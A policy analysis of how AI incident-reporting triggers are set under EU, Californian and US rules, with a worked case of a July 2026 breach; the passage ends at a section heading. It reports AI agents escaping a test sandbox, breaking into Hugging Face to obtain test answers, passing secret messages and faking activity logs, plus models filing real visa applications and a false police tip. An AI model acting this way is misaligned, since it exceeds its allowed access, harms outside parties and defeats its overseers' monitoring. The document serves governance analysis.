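# One threshold or thresholds scaled to harm: how to set reporting triggers for AI incidents and capabilities

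## What a reporting trigger decides and the two ways to set one

Incident reporting means telling an outside body that a product or system has caused harm or nearly did. Airlines, hospitals, drug makers and nuclear plants have done it for decades, and since about 2023 lawmakers have been extending it to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Every reporting scheme needs a reporting trigger, the condition that determines which events and test results a company must report. If the trigger is too high, companies don't have to report some dangerous failures, and if it is too low, the authority has to find the important reports among thousands of others.

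### Who reports to whom, and what for

The company that built or sells an AI system usually reports to a government body. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the European Commission's AI Office in the EU and to the Office of Emergency Services in California, while US federal agencies run voluntary channels. Triggers matter most for mandatory reporting like that in the EU and California. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes this from voluntary reporting and from citizen reporting, in which the public, journalists and watchdog groups report what they have seen.

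The duty to report falls on companies partly because they hear about problems first. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which consumers told the shop or service provider about faulty products 81% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. Without set rules, companies decide for themselves when and how to report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents (AI systems that act on their own) had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by email to a general public inbox. Clear duties are still scarce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which covers places such as Australia, the United Kingdom and Israel, records 27 provisions that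 impose or recommend reporting of serious incidents and 78 confirmed absences.

Governments want these reports for more than one reason. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), on the EU's reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, puts early warning first, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns early. Accountability comes next, meaning the provider has to answer for what its system did. Safety engineers tend to care most about learning, since a company that reads about a competitor's fault can fix its own before anyone gets hurt.

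These aims favor different triggers. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and note that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. US aviation separates learning from enforcement. Pilots and other staff send safety reports to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and the regulator cannot, with certain exceptions, use the reports for enforcement. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. For accountability, Wei and Heim point to Kesari (2023), who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms took more care.

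An authority that mainly wants accountability can therefore wait for confirmed, serious harm. One that wants early warning has to accept some false alarms, and one that wants to learn from incidents also needs reports of close calls. Much of the disagreement about where to set the trigger is disagreement about which of these purposes the reports should serve.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

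The most widely borrowed definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, start from whether harm has happened. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

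- injury or damage to people's health, which includes mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident involving any of the same four harms. A serious AI incident involves a more severe form of one of these harms, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. Perset and Aranda add that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

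A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The OECD classifies near misses as hazards, while Wei and Heim count them as incidents. So does the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, whose definition includes a "near harm event". A compliance team's workload may therefore depend on which definition of "incident" a document uses, and the difference is probably large. In hospital figures from Mansouri and colleagues (2016), which Wei and Heim quote, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and under 1% did major harm.

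Whether companies should have to report near misses is disputed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, makes mandatory reporting of near misses its first recommendation, because recent failures taught important lessons without triggering any clear duty to report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better, because a broad mandate buries serious reports and discourages companies from sharing early signs freely. The Forum's preference is unsurprising, since its members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would have to file the extra reports. Its concern about volume is still fair if AI reporting resembles hospital reporting, but it is a stronger objection to requiring reports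 of every near miss than to requiring reports of a few named types.

US federal guidance from October 2026 instead leaves outside harm out of its definition of a "control incident." *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes such an incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the limits its operator had set. An Anthropic model did something close to this during a test. When the practice copy of a government form failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. In the OECD's terms that looks like a hazard at most, but it fits the federal definition well.

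All of these definitions concern events, whereas a capability report concerns something a model is able to do. If a test shows that a model gives useful help in making a biological weapon, there may be no event, only a finding and a forecast. The Frontier Model Forum puts "capabilities of concern" under voluntary information sharing and keeps incident reporting for specific events. US law has a similar gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, conclude that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, consumer harm or a sector-specific rule that requires disclosure. Casualty counts cannot trigger capability reports, so these reports rely on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must act or report.

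### One bar or a bar that moves

A uniform threshold is one fixed trigger for every domain, whatever harm is possible there. The clearest current example is California's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The same threshold applies whether the model writes advertising copy or helps run a water plant.

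A stakes-weighted trigger is easier to meet where the possible harm is greater. Regulators and researchers usually call such triggers "severity-based", "risk-based" or "graduated". *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses "graduated" for the EU's rules on computer failures at banks, which combine several measures such as the share of customers affected, the length of the outage and the cost. An always-report list is the extreme case of a stakes-weighted trigger. The World Health Organization's rules, for example, require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, because by the time there are many cases it is too late to contain the disease.

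The case for scaling thresholds to harm is that a missed report does far more damage in some domains than in others, so a single threshold is too high for some and too low for the rest. The case for a single threshold is more practical. Nobody has to argue about which domain an event belongs to, and reports from different industries stay comparable.

### Five things a rule can scale

"Weighted" can describe several parts of a rule, and a rule-maker can adjust each of them alone.

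Most people think of a reporting trigger in terms of how much harm it requires, such as one death, fifty injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Events on an always-report list require no harm at all.

A reporting trigger sets how sure one must be that the AI system caused the harm. It can require proof or only reasonable suspicion. The first check in Gomez and colleagues' framework is whether AI was a causal factor, and it allows for different levels of confidence in the answer.

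A reporting trigger also sets a deadline, which can run from hours to weeks, and the starting point matters as much as the length. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that the company detected it in late September and the department heard about it in early October. Counted from detection, the delay was between a few days and a couple of weeks. The police counted from the tip and complained of a delay of about two months.

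A reporting trigger can decide how much detail a report must contain. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items that a report could contain and makes seven of them mandatory. A rule could require all 29 after a death and only the seven otherwise. It could also require a short notice immediately and a full report later, which Wei and Heim think may suit high-severity AI incidents.

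California's incident rule applies only to developers whose models exceed a set amount of training computation. Such a limit tracks risk well only if the dangerous systems are the large ones. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think reporting has to extend further, partly because a University of Toronto demonstration showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading computer worm.

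A regime can be uniform in one of these respects and weighted in another. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies the same list of harms to every high-risk system but sets deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for the rest.

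### Forty people and a chatbot

In an invented example, a chatbot wrongly tells 40 people over three weeks that a common painkiller is safe to take with their blood-thinning medicine. Thirty-one of them ignore the advice or check with a pharmacist, seven take the painkiller and notice nothing, and two go to hospital with internal bleeding and recover. The table sets out two made-up rules, one uniform and one weighted, and the uniform rule uses California's casualty figure. The last column shows how the weighted rule would handle the same chatbot misquoting a shop's refund terms.

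| What the rule sets | Uniform rule, any domain | Weighted rule, medical advice | Weighted rule, refund terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needed | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | One serious injury, or ten people who received advice that could kill | Total losses above $1 million |
| Certainty needed | Confirmed link to the chatbot | Reasonable suspicion | Confirmed link to the chatbot |
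| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 3 days from discovery | Yearly summary |
| Detail | Full form | Short notice, full account within 30 days | A count of cases |
| Who must report | Developers of the largest models | Any company offering the chatbot to the public | Developers of the largest models |

Under the uniform rule, the company reports nothing, because two serious injuries are far short of 51, and even 40 would be too few if everyone had bled. Under the weighted rule, the tenth conversation triggers a report. If the 40 conversations were evenly spaced, the tenth came on the sixth day, possibly before anyone had reached hospital.

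However well the trigger is placed, a company can report by that early date only if someone there has noticed the event. Sidhu and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

A uniform threshold can also be low. A threshold of one hospital admission in any domain would cover the two bleeding cases, but it would also cover the hiker who broke an ankle on a route the chatbot suggested, and the authority would have to read both kinds of report.

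### Three tests for a trigger

The first test of a trigger is whether it misses events that the authority would want to know about. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but meets neither of California's figures. GovAI notes that state officials judged that the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold.

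The second is legibility, meaning whether people can tell what the rule requires and whether two readers would reach the same answer. "More than 50 people" is clear. The EU's category for infringements of laws protecting fundamental rights is much less clear because, as Gomez and colleagues point out, a company would first have to map every relevant obligation, decide what breaks each one, and find signs of it in its own data. Weighted rules add a difficulty because someone has to assign each case to a domain. The blood-thinner advice is plainly medical, but advice on fasting for weight loss could be classed as medical or not.

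The third test is resistance to gaming, which asks whether a company can avoid a report by changing its paperwork but not its conduct. Kesari's work on data breaches, which Wei and Heim also describe, gives an example. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then stayed quiet even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. The chatbot company could use similar loopholes under either rule. It could log 40 separate one-person events or file the advice under "wellness". Where the rule requires a confirmed link, it could avoid asking the 40 users what happened next.

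## What current AI laws require to be reported, and what they scale

Real reporting rules are more complicated than the two hypothetical ones for the painkiller chatbot. As of December 2026, the binding rules come from the EU's AI Act and US state laws, while the US federal government relies on requests and voluntary practices. The rules differ on how quickly a company must report and whether anyone must be hurt before a report is required.

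### The four harms in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act creates two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, a legal class that takes in software for sorting job applicants or scoring credit, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most advanced models on the market. Both duties concern serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

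- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition covers only harm that has happened, so it excludes near misses. It sets no minimum number of victims, so one death is enough. Beyond that, much depends on the word "serious", which the Act does not define.

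The European Commission tried to fill that gap in its draft guidance of September 2025, which sets very different thresholds for the four harms. The threshold for health is low. An illness or injury that puts someone in hospital counts, as does a temporary impairment of a body function. Either bleeding case in the chatbot example would meet that threshold.

The reporting threshold is much higher for infringements of fundamental rights. The Act's clause does not include the word "serious", but the draft limits reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". The Commission wants to limit the number of reports because authorities would otherwise receive some that require no action from them. Its examples of reportable infringements include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The draft puts no number on "large scale", so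 a company that finds 30 wrongly rejected applicants has to guess whether it must report them.

Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. The minimum loss therefore rises with the price, from €1,000 for a €20,000 car to €10 million for a €200 million factory.

The critical infrastructure clause has the strictest wording, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The draft's examples of irreversible damage are the loss of records that nobody can reconstruct, contaminated water, and a power substation that takes years to replace. If a faulty AI controller blacked out a city for three days and engineers then restored everything, the outage would be serious but probably not irreversible. It would become reportable under the health clause if someone died or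 went to hospital because of it.

The draft treats causation fairly broadly, so harm can count even if the AI system was not its only cause. If software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result, the harm to the patient counts as an indirect result. The draft excludes harm from unexpected user errors, but not from misuse the provider could have foreseen.

All of this is still provisional. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The consultation on the draft ran from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields. As of late July 2026, the Commission had not yet published a final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The 5% floor and the "large scale" test are therefore the Commission's opening position, and either could change.

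### Article 73's deadlines

Under Article 73, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a provider must report "immediately" in every case, and no later than two days after becoming aware of the incident for critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for the rest. The two-day limit also covers a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. The Commission's draft applies this limit only if the infringement is also a serious incident.

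The article also requires less certainty for deaths. For most harms, a provider must report at once when it has established a causal link, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. A provider needing more time can send an incomplete report first and a full one later, and the draft recommends this when nobody yet knows whether a disruption is irreversible.

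Deployers and national authorities also have deadlines. Under the draft, Freshfields explains, a deployer (the organisation using the system) must tell the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident, and must take over the provider's duties if it cannot reach the provider. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

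### Whether Article 73 binds anyone before December 2027

The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the EU delayed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

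The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a later chapter, and nothing in the Omnibus postpones it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) stresses that the postponement does not affect obligations outside Chapter III. On its face, Article 73 has therefore applied since August 2026.

But the duty doesn't apply to anyone yet. It falls on providers of high-risk AI systems, and no system legally counts as high-risk until the rules in Article 6 start to apply. Those rules are part of the postponed Section 1.

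The amended Article 111(2) has the same effect. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it applies the whole Regulation to high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date "only if" their designs change significantly from that date on. A provider selling a hiring tool today is therefore outside Article 73 unless it significantly redesigns the tool after the rules begin.

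In practice, Article 73 binds no one before 2 December 2027. One could argue that it applies sooner, because legislators who wanted to delay it could have listed it among the delayed provisions, and because a hiring tool is a high-risk system in the ordinary sense of the words whether or not Article 6 applies yet. That reading seems weak to me, since it has to explain away Article 111(2) as well as Article 6.

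The exemption for existing systems will also outlast the delay. According to the Omnibus's recitals, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. A vendor that sells its first copy of a screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without having to report incidents. Providers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

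Even after 2027, Article 73 will cover fewer harms than its list suggests. If a high-risk system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, its provider reports only infringements of fundamental-rights law under Article 73 and reports injuries under the device rules. The same limit applies to providers in the listed high-risk uses who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. This saves companies from reporting twice, but AI authorities may not learn of many of the deaths and injuries unless other regulators pass on the reports.

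The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that builds both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system on top of it will in most cases report to the Commission's AI Office, which then informs a national authority.

### General-purpose models: a duty that already applies

Article 55 already applies, since the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the article as requiring a provider to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 55 sets no deadline in days.

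The numbers come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its drafters, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. Measure 9.3 gives signatories these limits for a first report:

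- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law

Each reporting deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. If a signatory's model powered the painkiller chatbot, the signatory would have to report even one hospital admission within 15 days. Another company may run the chatbot, so the Code also commits signatories to look for incidents in media and police reports, social media posts and incident databases, and to make it easier for downstream companies and users to report incidents to them.

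The first report contains seven items, including dates, the harm, the chain of events and the signatory's response. The signatory sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report, which adds a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving it. The Code asks for detail that fits the severity of the incident, so both the detail and the speed of reporting scale with severity.

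Near-miss data appears only in the last item of the full report, as an example of a pattern that may be connected to a serious incident. A signatory with no serious incident does not have to file a report under Measure 9.3, however many near misses it has had.

### Whether the five-day clock needs later harm

If thieves copy a frontier model's weights but nobody has yet used the copy, Measure 9.3, read alone, gives the company five days to report the theft. It lists a serious breach alongside deaths and disruptions as something a model's involvement can lead to, and it requires no further consequence. Under the glossary, even unauthorised "access" to weights in secure storage counts as exfiltration.

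But Measure 9.3 belongs to a commitment about serious incidents, and under the same glossary the Act's own definitions take priority where the two conflict. Theft of weights is not one of the four harms listed in Article 3(49). A company's lawyers could therefore argue that the five-day limit only shortens the deadline for reporting breaches that have also injured someone, damaged property or infringed rights.

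They would have to consider whether the theft is itself one of the four harms. It might count as serious harm to property, although the Commission's draft test for high-risk systems depends on whether the owner can still use the property, and a company whose weights have been copied still has them. A breach that exposes many people's personal data is more likely to count, as an infringement of data protection law.

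The argument that a theft of model weights becomes reportable only once harm follows is probably the stronger one about what Article 55 requires, since a voluntary code cannot widen the Act. But it is a poor reading of what the Code's signatories promised. If weights were stolen in March and first used in an attack in September, the company would not owe a report until September, when the copies might be anywhere. The Code is also meant to be read in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A signatory should therefore count the reporting deadline from the theft. It risks little by doing so, because under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office could settle the question with a sentence of guidance.

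### California's four categories

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers developers of the largest models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

- unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
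- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Summaries of SB 53 differ on when the theft of model weights must be reported. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says the theft must result in death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which would include property damage above $1 billion. Mayer Brown (2025) lists only death and bodily injury, which matches the enacted text. Property damage counts only through the separate category for catastrophic risk. If thieves used stolen weights to drain $300 million from banks and hurt nobody, the developer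 would have nothing to report under SB 53.

The figures of more than 50 people or $1 billion are part of the definition of catastrophic risk, which also requires the harm to arise from a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that is already public in a similar form does not count.

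The law therefore covers fewer incidents than its casualty threshold alone would. If the chatbot's advice had put 60 people in hospital, exceeding the threshold of 50, the developer would probably still not have had to report it, because bad medical advice is not a weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape from control.

The casualty threshold for weight theft and loss of control is far lower. One bodily injury is enough, and it need not be serious. Deception is reportable even if no one is hurt, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and it is harder than counting casualties. The statute's definitions do not include "loss of control".

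A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and a loss of control qualifies only once it has caused a death or injury. A developer that has lost control of a model and expects it to hurt someone soon may therefore have no duty under this rule until someone is hurt, unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

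The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. These four items are the same whether the incident injured an employee or caused a catastrophe. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the state exempts developers' reports from public records requests. Mayer Brown notes that the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information, so other developers may learn of a failure long after it happened and without much detail.

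SB 53 also has a time-based trigger. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This gives the state some information that incident-based reporting would not.

### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use California's term "critical safety incident", its four categories and its threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, while California gives them 15 days. A company that operates in both states will in practice have to meet New York's deadline, since the same event will usually be reportable in each.

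No general federal statute requires AI companies to report incidents. The FRONTIER Act is a bill and creates no duty unless Congress passes it. A White House task force has demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately, but that demand lacks the force of a statute with defined events and penalties. Article 73 of the EU AI Act also uses the word "immediately", but it sets an outer limit in days that a company can plan around.

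In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices with the widest definition of a control incident in the US. Under these practices, an agent breaking out of its limits is enough to count as an incident, while California also requires an injury or proof of deception that raises catastrophic risk.

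### What each rule fixes and what it scales

The table shows which parts of the three most detailed rules are the same for every event and which change with the event. A quick reading of these laws could suggest that they vary only the reporting deadline and keep the threshold fixed.

| Rule | What it fixes | What it scales |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (no one bound in practice before 2 December 2027) | One list of four harms, each of which must have happened | Deadline: 2, 10 or 15 days. Certainty: suspicion is enough for a death |
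| AI Act, Article 55, with Measure 9.3 of the Code | The same four harms, with serious cyber breaches added on the wider reading | Deadline: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days. Detail: more for severe incidents |
| California, SB 53 | A four-item report; a clock that starts at discovery | Harm: none for deception, one injury for weight theft or loss of control, more than 50 people or $1 billion for catastrophic risk. Deadline: 15 days or 24 hours |

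The description fits the EU fairly well. The list of harms is the same for every system, and mainly the reporting deadline varies. The threshold also varies somewhat under the Commission's draft interpretation of "serious", which makes a single hospital admission reportable but not a single discriminatory rejection. The deadlines do not simply follow severity. A destroyed substation with no casualties must be reported within two days, while a death must be reported within ten, probably because a failed power or water system can go on hurting people while the authority waits for the report.

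California's law does not fit this pattern. It has only two reporting deadlines, and it varies mainly in how much harm must occur before an incident is reportable. Some of that variation follows the stakes. A model that deceives its developer may be an early sign of the worst outcomes, and the law requires a report even if no one has been hurt. The rule for weight theft does not follow the stakes. A stolen model could help someone build a weapon years later, yet California requires a report only if the theft results in an injury, while the Code, on the wider reading, requires one within five days of the company learning of the theft.

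The distinction matters most to an authority that wants early warning. A shorter deadline speeds up reports of harm that has already happened, and a two-day limit on reporting infrastructure failures starts only after the infrastructure has failed. To learn of a danger before it hurts anyone, the authority needs a reporting trigger that doesn't require harm. Among the binding incident rules here, only the deception category clearly has one.

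## A worked case: the July 2026 Hugging Face breach under each rule

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The breach injured nobody, but OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". It is a useful case for comparing the rules in California and the EU because it was plainly serious yet caused almost none of the harms they list.

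### What happened and who disclosed it

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct route to the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the sandbox with code packages, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face because they guessed that it held the test answers. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part.

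Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It told law enforcement, but it did not yet know whose AI had attacked it.

The order of events matters for the reporting deadlines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

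- Late May: an OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- 5 July: OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, closes some of the gaps and resumes testing.
- 11 July: agents start running commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the breach.
- 19 and 20 July: a security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it connects the activity to Hugging Face a day later.
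- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its role.

### Three categories that need harm

Only California's law was in force in July, but New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so the analysis would be the same in each state. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Mackenzie Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests the breach against the four categories and finds that three do not apply because they require actual harm.

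| Category | The July breach | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights that causes death or injury | No death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An attack that no human directed, but nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Agents acted outside OpenAI's control for days, but injured nobody | No |
| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Unclear |

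The breach fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk, since OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. It fell short only in the amount of harm. If the agents had knocked out a clinic's computers and one patient had been injured, the loss-of-control category would probably have applied, even though the agents' behaviour and OpenAI's mistakes would have been the same.

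### The deception category

The fourth category has three elements, and an incident must meet all of them.

This element requires the model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have done so, since they bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. They also offer a more innocent reading, in which the agents used every available means to solve the task and hid nothing. They wrote in July, when little evidence was public. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had given access, published their findings. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the groups found that agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. If the agents faked the logs to mislead OpenAI's monitoring, this element appears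 to be met.

The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this exception as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, while OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on set tasks.

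The hardest element is that the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any gain in capability raises the possible damage, and that a breach with limited financial loss and no injuries is far from mass casualties. OpenAI's August account strengthens the case that the breach meets this element, and a regulator could quote it to the company. It calls the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". But the statute gives no baseline for measuring an increase, so a company that doesn't want to report can always dispute this element.

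More broadly, Arnold and Llerena object that the category is circular. A developer often needs a full investigation to learn whether a model was deceptive or has raised the risk of catastrophe, but incident reports exist to start that kind of investigation. The timing in this case supports their argument, since California allows 15 days from discovery and OpenAI published its full technical report 38 days after the 19 July alert.

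State officials decided that the breach was not reportable. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The hearing came 16 days before the METR and Redwood report, so the officials may not have known about the faked logs. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the US think tank IAPS, also concludes that the breach likely falls below the state thresholds. In late November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no AI breakout so far had clearly met those thresholds.

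A broader reading of the deception category would have mattered most in May. If OpenAI had treated the message board and the unauthorised internet access as a critical safety incident when its team saw them, a report would have been due around mid-June, roughly a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. But someone would have had to understand what the team had seen, and OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant.

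A California report would also have contained very little, because it has only four short items. Arnold and Llerena list what an outsider would need to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what pressure the test put on the models, and how long the breach went undetected. OpenAI has voluntarily disclosed some of this in far more detail than the law requires, but it also set the limits of those disclosures. Mission Local notes that METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

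### Whether the EU's AI Act covers a model in testing

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to, mainly because Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market.

Anselm Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Centre for European Policy, August 2026) that the breach likely falls outside the reporting duty, because Article 55 applies to providers whose models are already on the market, and this model was unreleased and being tested internally. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding capability tests before release. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the breach was reportable, but they warn that future incidents may not be.

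One argument for coverage is that the exemption does not extend to testing in the real world, and the agents attacked a real company. According to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, it is unclear how this applies to an escape from a supposedly contained test. The argument seems weak if the Act is read literally, since companies plan real-world tests and an escape is an accident. It is stronger if the Act is read in light of its purpose. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

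The Commission has suggested another route, telling MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it would judge each incident case by case. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that the Commission's case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty".

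*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has also said providers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. That does not settle the point, because the duties apply only to models that fall under the Act. The prototype behind most of the breach was never going to be released. If only release ends the exemption, a company could use its most capable model in-house for years without having to report an incident involving it.

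GPT-5.6 Sol probably offers a better argument than either of these. OpenAI described only the other model as "pre-release", which implies that Sol was already on the market. If so, the exemption for work before release does not cover Sol's part in the breach. That part was small, but Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI could reply that Sol without its usual filters was not the product it sold, but the Act regulates the model, and the filters are not part of the model.

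### Whether the breach was a serious incident

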